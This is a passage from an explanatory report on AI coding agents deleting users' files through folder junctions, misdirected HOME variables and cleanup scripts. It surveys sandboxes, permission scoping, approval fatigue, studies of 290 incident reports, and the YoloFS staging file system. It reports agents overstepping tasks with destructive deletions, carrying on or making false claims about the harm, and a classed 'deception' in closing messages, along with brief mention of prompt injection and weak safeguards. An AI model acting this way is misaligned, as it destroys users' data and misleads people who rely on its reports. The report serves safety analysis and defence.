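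If the script removes only the link, it also deletes notes.txt first. When it reaches data, it detects that it is a junction and removes that one entry without opening the folder it points to. It then removes the mirror folder, and both live files are still there.

The table compares these two with the partial safeguard in TechRadar's second account:

| Path | Follows the link | Protects only the top level | Removes only the link |
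|---|---|---|---|
| `mirror\notes.txt` | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| `mirror\data\prices.csv` | live file deleted | skipped | never reached |
| `mirror\data\2024\options.csv` | live file deleted | live file deleted | never reached |
| Live files left | 0 | 1 | 2 |

As on Linux, deleting a symbolic link on Windows leaves its target alone, according to Microsoft's *Symbolic Link Effects on File Systems Functions*. This does not protect a file when the link is a folder higher up in its path, as it is for options.csv.

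A dry run might not have revealed the problem either. A list of the paths the script used would have included `C:\work\mirror\data\2024\options.csv`, which looks like part of the old copy. To reveal the problem, the list would have to show where each path really leads. The total of 55,550 files would also have been a warning, because it is more than seven times the number in the old mirror.

### Why the files look like duplicates

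A duplicate search in the same folders would have counted one file as two, as with the Meyer report in the consultant's shortcut folder. An agent that searched `C:\work` and followed the junction would find `options.csv` under both `mirror` and `live`, with identical contents. With the developer's 614 junctions, the search could have listed tens of thousands of live files as duplicates of themselves.

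Choosing carefully which copy to keep doesn't help. An agent that decides to keep everything in live and delete the matches in mirror still deletes the live files, because there is only one copy of each.

The agent can check whether two paths lead to the same file by comparing the files' system identifiers. On Unix-like systems, the identifier is the inode number plus the device number, since files on different disks can share an inode number. On Windows, it is a file number plus the volume's serial number. Python's `os.path.samefile` makes the comparison on both. The agent can also resolve each path to its real location with `os.path.realpath`. In the example, the mirror path to options.csv resolves to `C:\work\live\data\2024\options.csv`.

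The two tests together also distinguish junctions from hard links:

| What the two paths are | Same hash | Same identifier | Same resolved path | After deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately stored duplicates | yes | no | no | the other copy remains |
| Hard links to one file | yes | yes | no | the file remains under the other name |
| One file reached directly and through a junction | yes | yes | yes | the file is gone |

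Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions* says that programs can delete hard links in any order, and that junctions "operate identically to hard links" except that they link folders and can cross between local disks. This comparison is misleading for deletion. If the mirror had consisted of hard links to the live files, the cleanup would have removed only the extra names. Editing those files in place would still have changed the live data, so the mirror would not have been a safe test copy.

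One file can occasionally have two different resolved paths. On Linux, for example, an administrator can attach the same folder in two places without using a link. The safest rule for a duplicate cleanup is therefore to leave both paths alone whenever the identifiers match.

### Why Git could not restore the files

According to Centrum.cz, the script deleted the objects, refs and logs folders inside .git, where Git keeps a project's history. The objects folder holds the contents of every version Git has recorded. Refs stores which version each branch is on, and logs stores which versions the branches were on earlier.

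Git's index, a file that lists every tracked path with a hash of its contents, survived and still listed 7,221 files. A file can't be rebuilt from its hash, so the developer could see what was missing but had nothing to restore it from. The index might still have been useful with recovery software, which often returns files without their names, because Git can hash each recovered file and identify it by finding the matching hash in the index.

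The index's survival also fits TechRadar's second account. The index is a file directly inside .git, while objects, refs and logs are folders there, so their contents are at least one level deeper. If one of the junctions led to .git, a safeguard that covered only the top level would have protected the index but let the script delete the contents of those folders. A script that followed every link without any safeguard would normally have deleted the index too, though it could have survived for another reason, such as a program having it open at the time.

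The script could reach the Git history as easily as the files, which is why Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) distinguishes a local Git repository from an independent backup. A simpler command can do the same damage. Zhong and colleagues collected one report in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf` in a project's top folder instead of its build folder, destroying .git and at least 76 commits, or recorded versions, that the user had not yet sent to another server.

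The options developer had no current copy elsewhere either. In an archived version of the post quoted by TechRadar, the developer admits to "not properly using GitHub", where many programmers keep remote copies of their projects. Most commenters on Reddit treated this as the real mistake.

They were right that a remote copy would have helped, but it probably would not have been enough. If the index covered the whole project, Git was tracking only 7,221 files, and the other 41,000 or so deleted files were either Git's own storage or files that Git did not track, such as large data files, which developers often exclude. Sending every commit to GitHub would have preserved only the history and the tracked files, so the untracked files needed a separate backup.

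### Removing a folder that contains links

The agent could have avoided deleting anything by building the new mirror in a new folder, or by renaming the old one and leaving it for the developer to remove. Renaming changes only the top folder's name and doesn't touch the folders the junctions point to.

If the old mirror did have to go, the agent could have removed the links first:

1. List every junction and symbolic link in the mirror, with its target, without entering any of them.
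2. Remove each junction with `rmdir`, without the `/s` option that makes it delete contents. On a junction, this removes the link even if the target folder is full.
3. Check that the live folders still contain the same number of files as before.
4. Count the files left in the mirror. There should be 7,332.
5. Delete those files, resolving each path just before its deletion and stopping if it leads outside the mirror.

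The last check alone would have prevented the loss. It tests where the path ends up, so the script doesn't need to recognize a particular kind of link. The comparison has to include the separator after the folder's name, or a file in `C:\work\mirror-live` would count as inside `C:\work\mirror`.

Restricting the agent's access would have been safer than relying on its script. Windows checks permissions on the real file, whichever path a program uses to reach it. The developer could have run the agent under a separate Windows account that could read the live folders but not change or delete anything in them.

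A sandbox could do the same job, but Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux programs there. The sandbox would also need to block the agent from writing to the live folders. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code's file-writing and editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders. Like other policies on built-in tools, this setting does not cover scripts the agent runs from the command line, such as the one that deleted the developer's files.

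### Earlier junction losses

Claude Code had made this kind of mistake before. Zhong and colleagues' catalogue, which ends in March 2026, includes a case in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git project. It permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile, which holds their documents, desktop and settings. The project used pnpm, a package manager that links folders to save space, so the user may never have created a junction by hand or known that the project contained any.

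A less reliable source, a page called cc-safe-setup that promotes a safety add-on for Claude Code, lists a report of a similar loss. In that report, a junction pointed a project subfolder to the user's home folder, and the agent deleted the entire home folder through it.

In July 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that fixed a bug in how it removed worktrees on Windows. Before the fix, removing a worktree could delete files outside it if the worktree contained a junction or a symbolic folder link. The fix changed only Claude Code's own removal procedure, so it did not cover the deletion script that the options developer's agent wrote two months later.

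## Codex and Claude, July and August 2026: home directories deleted by cleanup commands

A variable in a script, like a linked folder, can point to a location the agent doesn't expect. In July and August 2026, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code deleted users' home directories with commands apparently meant to delete temporary files. A home directory holds a user's documents, settings and, usually, programming projects.

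### OpenAI's explanation

In mid-July, several developers reported that Codex had deleted their files while running GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. One of them was Matt Shumer, head of the AI company OthersideAI, who had given Codex a cleanup task on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent reviewing the work got the value of the HOME variable wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. The command deleted most of the files in Shumer's home directory before he could stop it.

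Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the deletions in a July 16 statement quoted by Willison (2026). They happened most often with full access mode on, which runs commands without a sandbox, and auto-review off, which would have had a second agent check risky actions. The model tried to change the HOME environment variable to define a temporary directory, but deleted the real home directory instead, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". OpenAI had investigated only "a handful of reports", so this may not explain every case.

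HOME is an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. It normally holds the path of the user's home directory, where many programs keep their settings. A developer who wants to test a program without touching those settings can point HOME to an empty folder, run the test and delete the folder. The statement doesn't include the commands that failed, but they could have looked like this:

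```
first tool call:     export HOME=/tmp/test-home
                     run the tests
second tool call:    rm -rf "$HOME"
```

In a single shell session, the last line deletes /tmp/test-home. But if the harness starts a new shell for each tool call, the change to HOME is lost after the first call. In the second call, HOME is the real home directory again, so `rm` deletes that instead of the test directory. `set -u` would not prevent this, because HOME is set.

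OpenAI already knew of a related tendency. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the system card, OpenAI's document on the model's behavior and risks, described the model looking for alternatives and taking destructive actions instead of asking the user. Instructions to be especially persistent made this worse.

### What OpenAI changed

Sottiaux said the model shouldn't delete files like this even when a user has deliberately turned the protections off, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. He promised a new developer message (standing instructions to the model), more guidance toward safer permission settings, and extra safeguards in the harness. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes him saying such incidents happen "extremely rarely", but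 he gave no rate. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex 0.144.5, released the same day, recognized more kinds of forced deletion commands.

Two second-hand summaries describe OpenAI's response. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident, which suggests that some users had not knowingly accepted the risk. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME and trained the model further to avoid destructive behavior.

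Instructions and training make the mistake less likely, but a check on the target can block the deletion when the agent makes the mistake anyway. Neither summary specifies whether the check also covers deletions inside a script the agent wrote, where the command line shows only the script's name.

### A safety test that deleted a home directory

In August, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory while Claude was testing a safeguard against unwanted deletions. According to Guillemot's account in *Bad news* (2026), agents kept filling his disk with gigabytes of temporary files in /tmp. He asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of /tmp that would be cleared afterward. Fable warned that an agent left open for a week could lose files it was still using, and wrote a script to detect active agents. Guillemot told it the script felt too complicated. Fable then began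 a critical review of its own design without being asked.

The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the session switched from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that deleting through a symbolic link in /tmp could destroy data elsewhere, a problem similar to the one that destroyed 48,218 of the options developer's files a month later. It therefore wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside /tmp. It tested the script on the real home directory to prove that the script was safe.

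There are two accounts of what went wrong. Guillemot wrote simply that the script "didn't work". According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the safeguard did work, and correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target. But the test ended with a cleanup step that used the same variable name:

```
target = home directory
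check that the safeguard rejects target      passes
delete target                                meant for the test's leftovers
```

If this is right, the test passed, and then a line that bypassed the safeguard deleted the files. Guillemot noticed that /tmp still had all its junk, but that fits both accounts.

The deletion removed 700 GB. Guillemot had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his data because many files were on GitHub and others existed in several places on the machine. Codex pieced together the fragments that disk recovery found.

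Tom's Hardware suggests that the automatic switch to Opus 4.8 contributed, because Fable 5 is better at coding and might have noticed the reused variable. This is conjecture, since no one has published a test of Fable 5 on the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake when it was OpenAI's newest model. Testing a deletion script on a real home directory was dangerous whichever model wrote it.

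A safer test would have used an empty folder in place of the home directory. If the safeguard had failed, the agent would have deleted only that folder. The script could also have printed whether it would delete each path, without deleting anything.

### Checking the value before deleting

An agent that creates a temporary folder should store its path in a variable that nothing else uses, such as SCRATCH_81. HOME is a poor choice because it already has a value, which the script will use if the change doesn't last. If SCRATCH_81 is lost, `set -u` stops the script because the variable is unset.

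Just before deleting the folder, the script should resolve the path to its real location and confirm that it is inside /tmp but is not /tmp itself. On a Mac, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, so the script has to resolve both paths before comparing them.

A bad value can also be visible in the command. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with this line, which Willison (2025) quotes from Claude's own analysis of the log:

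```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items are project folders. The last, `~/`, is shorthand for the home directory. The path was visible in the command, so a user who read to the end of the line could have caught the error. A program could also have caught it by listing the real location of every target before deleting any of them.

### Permission scoping

These checks work only if the agent includes them. Permission scoping, which limits an agent to the folders and operations its task needs, doesn't depend on the agent's code being right.

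The strictest option is read-only access. The agent can list files, compute hashes and propose changes, but the user has to carry them out. This suits duplicate cleanups because most of the work is comparing files. It would have prevented all the losses in this section.

A user can also limit the agent to changing files in one working folder. The operating system then blocks changes anywhere else, including those made by scripts that the agent starts. This would have saved most of Shumer's and Guillemot's files, but not necessarily all of them. `rm -rf` skips files it can't delete and deletes the rest, so if the working folder is inside the home directory, as it often is, a command to delete the home directory would still delete the files in the working folder.

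Taking away an agent's general right to delete is difficult under Linux's ordinary permissions. Deleting a file requires permission to change its folder, so an agent that can create files in a folder can usually delete files there too. Windows has a separate permission for deletion. Another option is to give the agent no shell, only a tool that moves files to quarantine. The tool would also have to refuse to replace existing files, since Cursor destroyed 882 images without using a delete command.

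Running the agent under a separate user account keeps it from changing the user's files and also sets HOME to the agent's own home directory. If a change to HOME were lost and the agent still ran `rm -rf "$HOME"`, the command would delete that directory instead of the user's.

A container is an isolated environment with its own file system, and it includes only the user's folders that the user attaches. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototype tools that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi in a separate Linux container. One of them uses Apple's container software. Users who attach their whole home directory for convenience lose most of the protection that a container provides.

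This table compares two of these measures with approving each command. The comparison applies when the project is in a subfolder and the separate account can change only the project.

| Case | Writing limited to the project | Separate account | Approval of each command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer, Codex | Saves everything outside the project | Same | Works if the user recognizes the path |
| Guillemot, Claude Code | Same | Same | Unlikely to help if the deletion is inside a test script |
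| Mac user, Claude Code, 2025 | Same | Same | Works if the user notices `~/` |
| Cursor user's D: drive, 2026 | Same | Same | Unlikely to help, because the command looks harmless |

### Cursor's deletion protection and auto-run

The Cursor user in the last row had a version from January 2026 with two protections turned on, one against deleting files and one against changing files outside the project. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, the user reports that the agent tried to remove a folder called US, which it had created by accident, by running `rmdir /s /q "US"` through a second command interpreter. The log showed deletions from the top of the D: drive instead, probably because of the kind of quoting problem that may have misdirected Gupta's files. The agent deleted more than 350 GB. The user's last backup was six weeks old, and after more than 15 hours of recovery work, 19 days of files that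 were not in Git were still missing.

Cursor's staff explained that both protections covered only file operations by Cursor's built-in tools, not commands in the terminal. Staff repeated this in another thread, *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*, and said they had seen a few similar reports. Users had little reason to expect this gap from the settings' names. The D: drive user wrote that anyone with both turned on should be able to feel safe from this kind of loss.

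In both threads, staff advised users to turn off auto-run so that Cursor would ask before every terminal command. That would help when a command is plainly wrong, but the D: drive user would have seen a request to delete a stray folder called US and might well have approved it. The auto-run setting controls whether anyone looks at a command first, but not what the command can reach, which depends on the sandbox.

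These staff replies describe Cursor as it was at the time, so the two protections may have changed since. Cursor's current sandbox does cover shell commands.

### Current settings in Codex and Claude Code

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) says that Codex by default lets commands write only in the workspace, normally the project folder. They can read much more of the disk but have no network access. OpenAI's documentation from March 2026 recommends this arrangement for folders under version control, with approval requests for anything beyond these limits, and read-only access for other folders.

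Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and users turn it on with the command `/sandbox`. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, shell commands can then write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added, except for some protected paths inside them. They can still read most of the machine, including files that hold passwords and keys. Claude's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. Claude can ask to rerun a command without the sandbox unless the user has chosen a strict mode.

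What the sandbox protects therefore depends on the folder in which the user starts the agent. If a user opens Claude Code in their home directory, that becomes the working directory, and the sandbox will let commands delete most of what is in it.

### What strict limits cost

Tight limits can block legitimate work. Installing a software package may require network access and a cache folder outside the project, and a build may use libraries from all over the disk. Bolin cites such breakage as a reason not to make the Codex defaults stricter.

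Some users turn the protection off. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says they had turned on full access because the agent could hardly create files in the sandbox. They later found about 240 GB missing from their D: drive. OpenAI had introduced auto-review in April 2026 partly to give such users another option. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users previously had to choose between frequent approval requests and full access with little oversight. With auto-review, the sandbox stays on and a separate agent, which can also make mistakes, decides whether an action may cross the sandbox's boundary.

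Vaughan wrote in July that every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 Sol had happened in full access mode without a sandbox. A later post in the Codex thread describes a possible exception, though it doesn't name the model. The contents of a Mac's Documents folder disappeared on September 22, 2026, the day the owner first used the Codex app. According to the post, the session had a sandbox limited to a Codex subfolder, and its log contained no command to delete or move anything else in Documents. The post also mentions a change to the Trash at about that time. The cause is unknown, but `rm` doesn't use the Trash, so something other than a shell command may have removed the files.

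A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, so a user who has an agent reorganize a photo library needs a different safeguard. The user can give the agent a copy of the library, or use staging, which keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them.

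## What a study of 290 reports found, and a file system that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents that destroyed, damaged or leaked files, then built a file system that holds every agent change for review, including changes made by shell commands. They presented the study and the file system at SOSP 2026, a leading conference on operating systems.

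### How they gathered the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, so they don't cover the home directories, images and linked folders that agents destroyed later that year. GitHub issues make up 205 of the 290 reports, and social media posts make up 31. Another 25 come from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight other agents for 35. Zhong and colleagues left out repeat reports of the same event and cases where the user had asked for the destruction.

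The study classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, in which someone suffered harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet caused demonstrated harm. The results on damage cover the 207 incidents and exploits, while the results on causes cover all 290.

The researchers read 100 of the reports and defined categories for them. An AI agent then labeled all 290, which let the researchers compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the rest of its work by hand and adjusted the definitions as they went. They give no figure for how often the agent's labels matched theirs.

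### What the agents did to the files

The percentages leave out reports that didn't contain the relevant information, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | damaged files by writing 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | inside the project 58%, outside it 42% |
| How did the agent react? | carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm 21%, made false claims about it 11% |
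| When did the user notice? | immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | easily 31%, with a lot of work 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

The 44% includes overwriting files, cutting them to zero bytes, and replacing working code with placeholders. The last two figures in the bottom row add up to 40%, the share of reports with a loss that nobody could fully reverse.

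The 68% figure is the most relevant to duplicate cleanups. An agent that deletes the wrong file usually doesn't detect the mistake, so its closing message will read the same as it would after a successful cleanup. In one report, Copilot deleted a project's core code and then announced that the task was complete.

Two of these figures are probably too high. People who restore a file from Git in a minute have little reason to write about it, so the 40% likely overstates how often such losses are permanent. The 83% likely overstates how quickly people notice, because someone who never misses a file can't report losing it. The 8% who never noticed are in the sample only because security researchers described those cases, which mostly involve stolen passwords and keys.

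### Causes

Zhong and colleagues trace 168 of the 290 reports to the model, 218 to the harness and 105 to the user. The counts add up to 491 because many reports have more than one cause. For example, a model may pick the wrong folder, the harness may fail to block the command, and the user may have turned approval off.

| Source of the failure | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | took an action that didn't match the user's intent | 130 |
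| Model | didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Model | followed an attacker's instructions hidden in a file or web page | 21 |
| Harness | a safeguard failed or was easy to get around | 147 |
| Harness | fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User | had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| User | approved a request that gave too little information | 31 |

The study has no separate label for mistaking one file for another, so its counts don't show how common the error is, even among reported losses. A deletion based on matching names would fall under the 130 mismatched actions, which include 76 where the model pursued the wrong goal and 50 where it went beyond the task.

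One catalogue entry describes a similar case. Anthropic's Cowork copied a set of iCloud files and deleted the originals with `rm -rf`, destroying 110 legal documents. The agent had copied zero-byte placeholders instead of the documents. A listing of the new folder would still have shown the expected names, and only the file sizes would have revealed the problem.

In 28 of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, the instruction was no longer in the model's context because the harness had condensed a long session to save space. A user might start a cleanup by telling the agent to compare files' contents before deleting anything, and that instruction could be gone by the time the agent starts deleting.

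The 218 reports that involve the harness include many of the 83 weaknesses, such as sandboxes that wouldn't start and approval settings that didn't work, so they don't show that harnesses cause three quarters of all losses. The study does confirm that filters on the text of commands are unreliable.

### What public complaints cannot show

The study gives no rate of loss per task, and the number of reports isn't enough to calculate one. Suppose 20 people report in one month that an agent deleted the wrong files. That is one report per 100,000 cleanups if users ran two million that month, but one per 100 if they ran 2,000. The number of unreported losses is also unknown.

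The counts also can't be used to rank the agents. Claude Code has more than three times as many reports as Copilot, but it may have had more users giving it risky work, and it has a busy public bug tracker. The reports are also concentrated in the sample's final weeks. About half of the Claude Code reports have issue numbers between 32,000 and 35,200, which were near the latest in the tracker at the time, so the dates are weak evidence of whether the problem was growing.

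*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a larger collection with the same limit. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools. Three language models voted on which ones might describe a safety failure, which left 789, and three people read those and confirmed 547. Al Hasan and Biswas state that such a collection cannot give the probability of failure per task.

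The most common failure in the sample was breaking an explicit instruction, which occurred in 221 issues. Destructive operations, defined in the study as irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorization, were second, with 134 issues (24.5%). Users lost data in 170 issues (31.1%). An issue can belong to several categories.

Zhong and colleagues found that deletions make up 39% of the damage, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that destructive operations make up 24.5% of the failures. These figures are compatible because Zhong and colleagues looked only at files, while Al Hasan and Biswas also counted failures such as insecure code and wasted cloud spending. The studies also distinguish deleting from overwriting differently. In one incident, an agent replaced 3,421 lines of working code with 555 lines that didn't work. Al Hasan and Biswas classed this as a destructive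 operation, but Zhong and colleagues might have counted it as damage by writing. Both teams used Claude Code's bug tracker, so some incidents are probably in both collections, and the two studies are not independent evidence.

They would also label an agent's closing message differently. If an agent deletes the Meyer report and says it has removed a duplicate, Zhong and colleagues would class the agent as unaware of the harm. Al Hasan and Biswas would probably call the message "false assurance", their term for presenting an unverified result with confidence, which they found in 50 issues. If the agent also said it had compared the two files when it hadn't, they would call that "deception", which they found in 86 issues. Al Hasan and Biswas stress that these terms describe what the agent wrote, not what the model intended.

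### Approval fatigue

The usual protection against a wrong deletion is to ask the user first, but people who have to approve a long series of harmless actions stop reading the requests, which is called approval fatigue. Suppose a session produces 200 requests, one of them harmful. Checking them properly, at 30 seconds each, takes an hour and 40 minutes. Clicking "yes" after two seconds each time takes less than seven minutes and gives the same result for the 199 harmless requests.

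Some users then switch to "YOLO" ("you only live once") mode, in which the agent runs everything without asking. Others leave the approval requests on but stop reading them. In one of the 290 reports, Claude repeatedly deleted configuration files with `rm -rf`, and the user had approved the command every time.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports the same habit among software practitioners, who said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the check when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a user trusts the agent or wants it to have more freedom.

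Even a user who reads every approval request may learn little, because most requests show the command but not its effects. For example, Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval request showed a long line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and then searched it. The request also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the editing command, which would have let Codex edit any other file the same way without approval.

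A duplicate cleanup could produce a request that is short and easy to read but no more useful:

```
shown to the user:    python3 remove_duplicates.py /clients
effect on the disk:   deletes /clients/meyer/report.docx
                      and 38 other client reports
```

The user wanted duplicates removed, and the script's name matches that request. To find out what the script does, the user would have to read the code and work out which files it would select on this disk.

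*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares existing approval methods and finds that most show a raw command on a single line. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) applies this to the command that deleted Shumer's home directory. A provider could promise to run only commands that the user has approved word for word, but the user would still not see which files the command would delete.

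*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could undo the action. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a second model reads a report of what a command actually did, then decides whether to keep the result.

### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues also let the command run first, but leave the final decision to the user. Their file system, YoloFS, runs on Linux and sits between the agent and the ordinary file system. They have connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini, whose harnesses pass each shell command to it.

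When the agent changes something, YoloFS leaves the original alone. If the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and the agent edits the copy. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS records that its path should appear empty. If the agent renames a file, YoloFS records that the new path should lead to the old file. The agent's later commands run as if all these changes were real, so it can continue working and run tests on the result.

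YoloFS also records each change in a journal, with the path and what was there before. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the net changes and can commit them to the disk, discard them or leave them for later. The agent cannot make this decision. The journal and the stored copies are on the disk, so they survive a crash.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by putting a marker in the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list contains something unexpected, the agent can go back to an earlier marker, and YoloFS rebuilds the files as they were at that point by replaying the journal. It keeps the abandoned part of the journal so that the user can see what went wrong and the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake.

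Undoing changes doesn't help if a command reads a password and sends it to somebody, so YoloFS can also block access to a path. The user can allow a path, deny it, make it read-only, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writing. A rule for a folder applies to everything in it unless a file or subfolder has its own rule. When YoloFS needs to ask, it pauses the command and denies access if nobody answers in time.

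These requests are easier to judge than a line of shell code. The user might see that a build command is trying to read a private key, and can refuse once and have that apply to all later commands.

YoloFS adds little delay. In the researchers' tests, it read and wrote files about as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux file system. In a longer test that involved building the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files at the end added 3.5 seconds.

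### A duplicate cleanup in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues describe their design in enough detail to trace how it would handle a duplicate cleanup, though they didn't test one. Suppose the consultant uses Linux and has allowed the agent to change the client folders.

| Step | Meyer report as the agent sees it | Meyer report on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds report.docx in two folders | present | present |
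| It deletes /clients/meyer/report.docx | gone | present |
| YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the deletion | gone | present |
| The consultant reviews the session | gone | present |
| The consultant discards the changes | present | present |
| Or the consultant commits them | gone | gone |

The report is safe until the last step. In the review, the consultant would see something like this:

```
Deleted: /clients/meyer/report.docx
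```

The line is accurate, but a consultant who has asked the agent to delete duplicate reports expects to see deleted reports. The line doesn't name the copy that supposedly remains or show that the two files have different contents. The consultant may still recognize the Meyer report as the only one. But with 39 such lines, the consultant could easily commit them all, and approval fatigue would return.

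A small extra program could make the review much more useful by putting deleted files with no remaining copy at the top of the list. These would include the Meyer report and any other file that exists only once. The deleted files are all still on the disk before the commit, so the program could hash each one and look for a remaining file with the same contents. It would also have to ignore matches reached through a link.

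The review works better for an overwrite. YoloFS records what was at the destination before each move. If the agent moves the Harlow report to /all-reports/report.docx and then moves the Meyer report to the same path, the list of net changes should show the Meyer report as renamed and the Harlow report as deleted. Nobody asked for a deletion, so both the agent and the consultant have a reason to look again. For the loop that Cursor ran on 883 images, the summary after the command should have included 882 deletions.

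YoloFS should help with linked folders too. If the agent deletes /desk/current/report.docx, Linux follows the link before the deletion reaches the file system, so the journal should contain the real path in the Meyer folder. YoloFS would not have helped the options developer, because it doesn't run on Windows.

Staged deletions don't free any space until the user commits them, just as moving files to a quarantine folder on the same disk doesn't free any. The copies of edited files take up additional space.

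### Testing YoloFS

The researchers ran two experiments. For the first, they wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary request has a hidden destructive effect. For example, the agent might have to run a program that checks code for errors but also deletes source files. In three tasks, the agent could read the harmful script directly. In five, it had to go through one or more other scripts to reach the harmful one, and in three, the harmful program was compiled and came with no source code. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. With YoloFS, the agent saw the list of changes after each command, but the researchers didn't tell it to look for damage.

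The second experiment measured how often agents interrupt the user during routine work. Each of its 112 tasks involved a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file. The operations took place inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link. A program acted as the user, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" where it could.

| Agent and model | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | User interactions per routine task |
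|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | agent reversed the damage in 8, user could still reject it in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | asked the user in 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash preview | damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

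The two Claude Code rows give the most informative comparison because they share the same harness and model. Without YoloFS, Claude prevented the damage only once, when it decompiled a program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it saw the damage in the list and undid it in 8 of 11 tasks. In one of them, a code formatter had deleted two documentation files and rewritten two source files. Claude investigated, went back to the snapshot and only then read the script.

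Codex asked the user every time because its sandbox had blocked the command. The request showed the command but not its hidden effect, so Zhong and colleagues don't count asking as preventing the harm.

Eleven tasks is a small sample, and it isn't random, because the team that built YoloFS also wrote the tasks. Even in a random sample, 8 successes in 11 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 90%. Two deleted files are also easy to spot in a list of four changes, but much harder to spot in the output of a cleanup that touches 5,000 files.

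In the second experiment, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's interruptions from 0.9 per task to 0.4. Codex also had 0.4 per task without YoloFS, because its sandbox lets commands write freely inside the project. The researchers counted an interaction only when the agent could not continue without the user, so they left out the final review of the changes, which is the user's main job with YoloFS. The experiment shows that the user can work undisturbed for longer, but it doesn't show how long the review takes or how many mistakes people catch in it.

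Models newer than any in the table, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, may recognize more of the damage.

### Damage that fits the task

Claude saw the damage in the three tasks it didn't correct, but considered it part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original folder. Claude treated the deletion as normal for a deployment. In another, an installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and Claude judged the new contents "safe and expected". In the third, a program meant to repair configuration files reset them, and Claude mistook the reset for the repair.

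A mistaken duplicate cleanup resembles these three tasks more than the other eight. The user has asked for deletions, so the agent expects to see a list of deleted files. If it believes that the Meyer report is a copy, it will take the line "Deleted: /clients/meyer/report.docx" as confirmation that its command worked. It then has no reason to go back to the snapshot, and the user's review may be the only remaining check. Zhong and colleagues tested no duplicates, so this is an inference from three small tasks with one model. But it suggests that the agent needs more than a chance to undo. It also needs different information, such as a warning that no other file has the same contents.

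### Benchmarks with a denominator

Later benchmarks measure how often agents cause harm on a fixed set of tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 150 command-line tasks. On average, the models completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing a specific kind of harm, such as deleting an unrelated file or loosening access permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, completing 45% without such harm, and Claude Opus 5 completed 41%.

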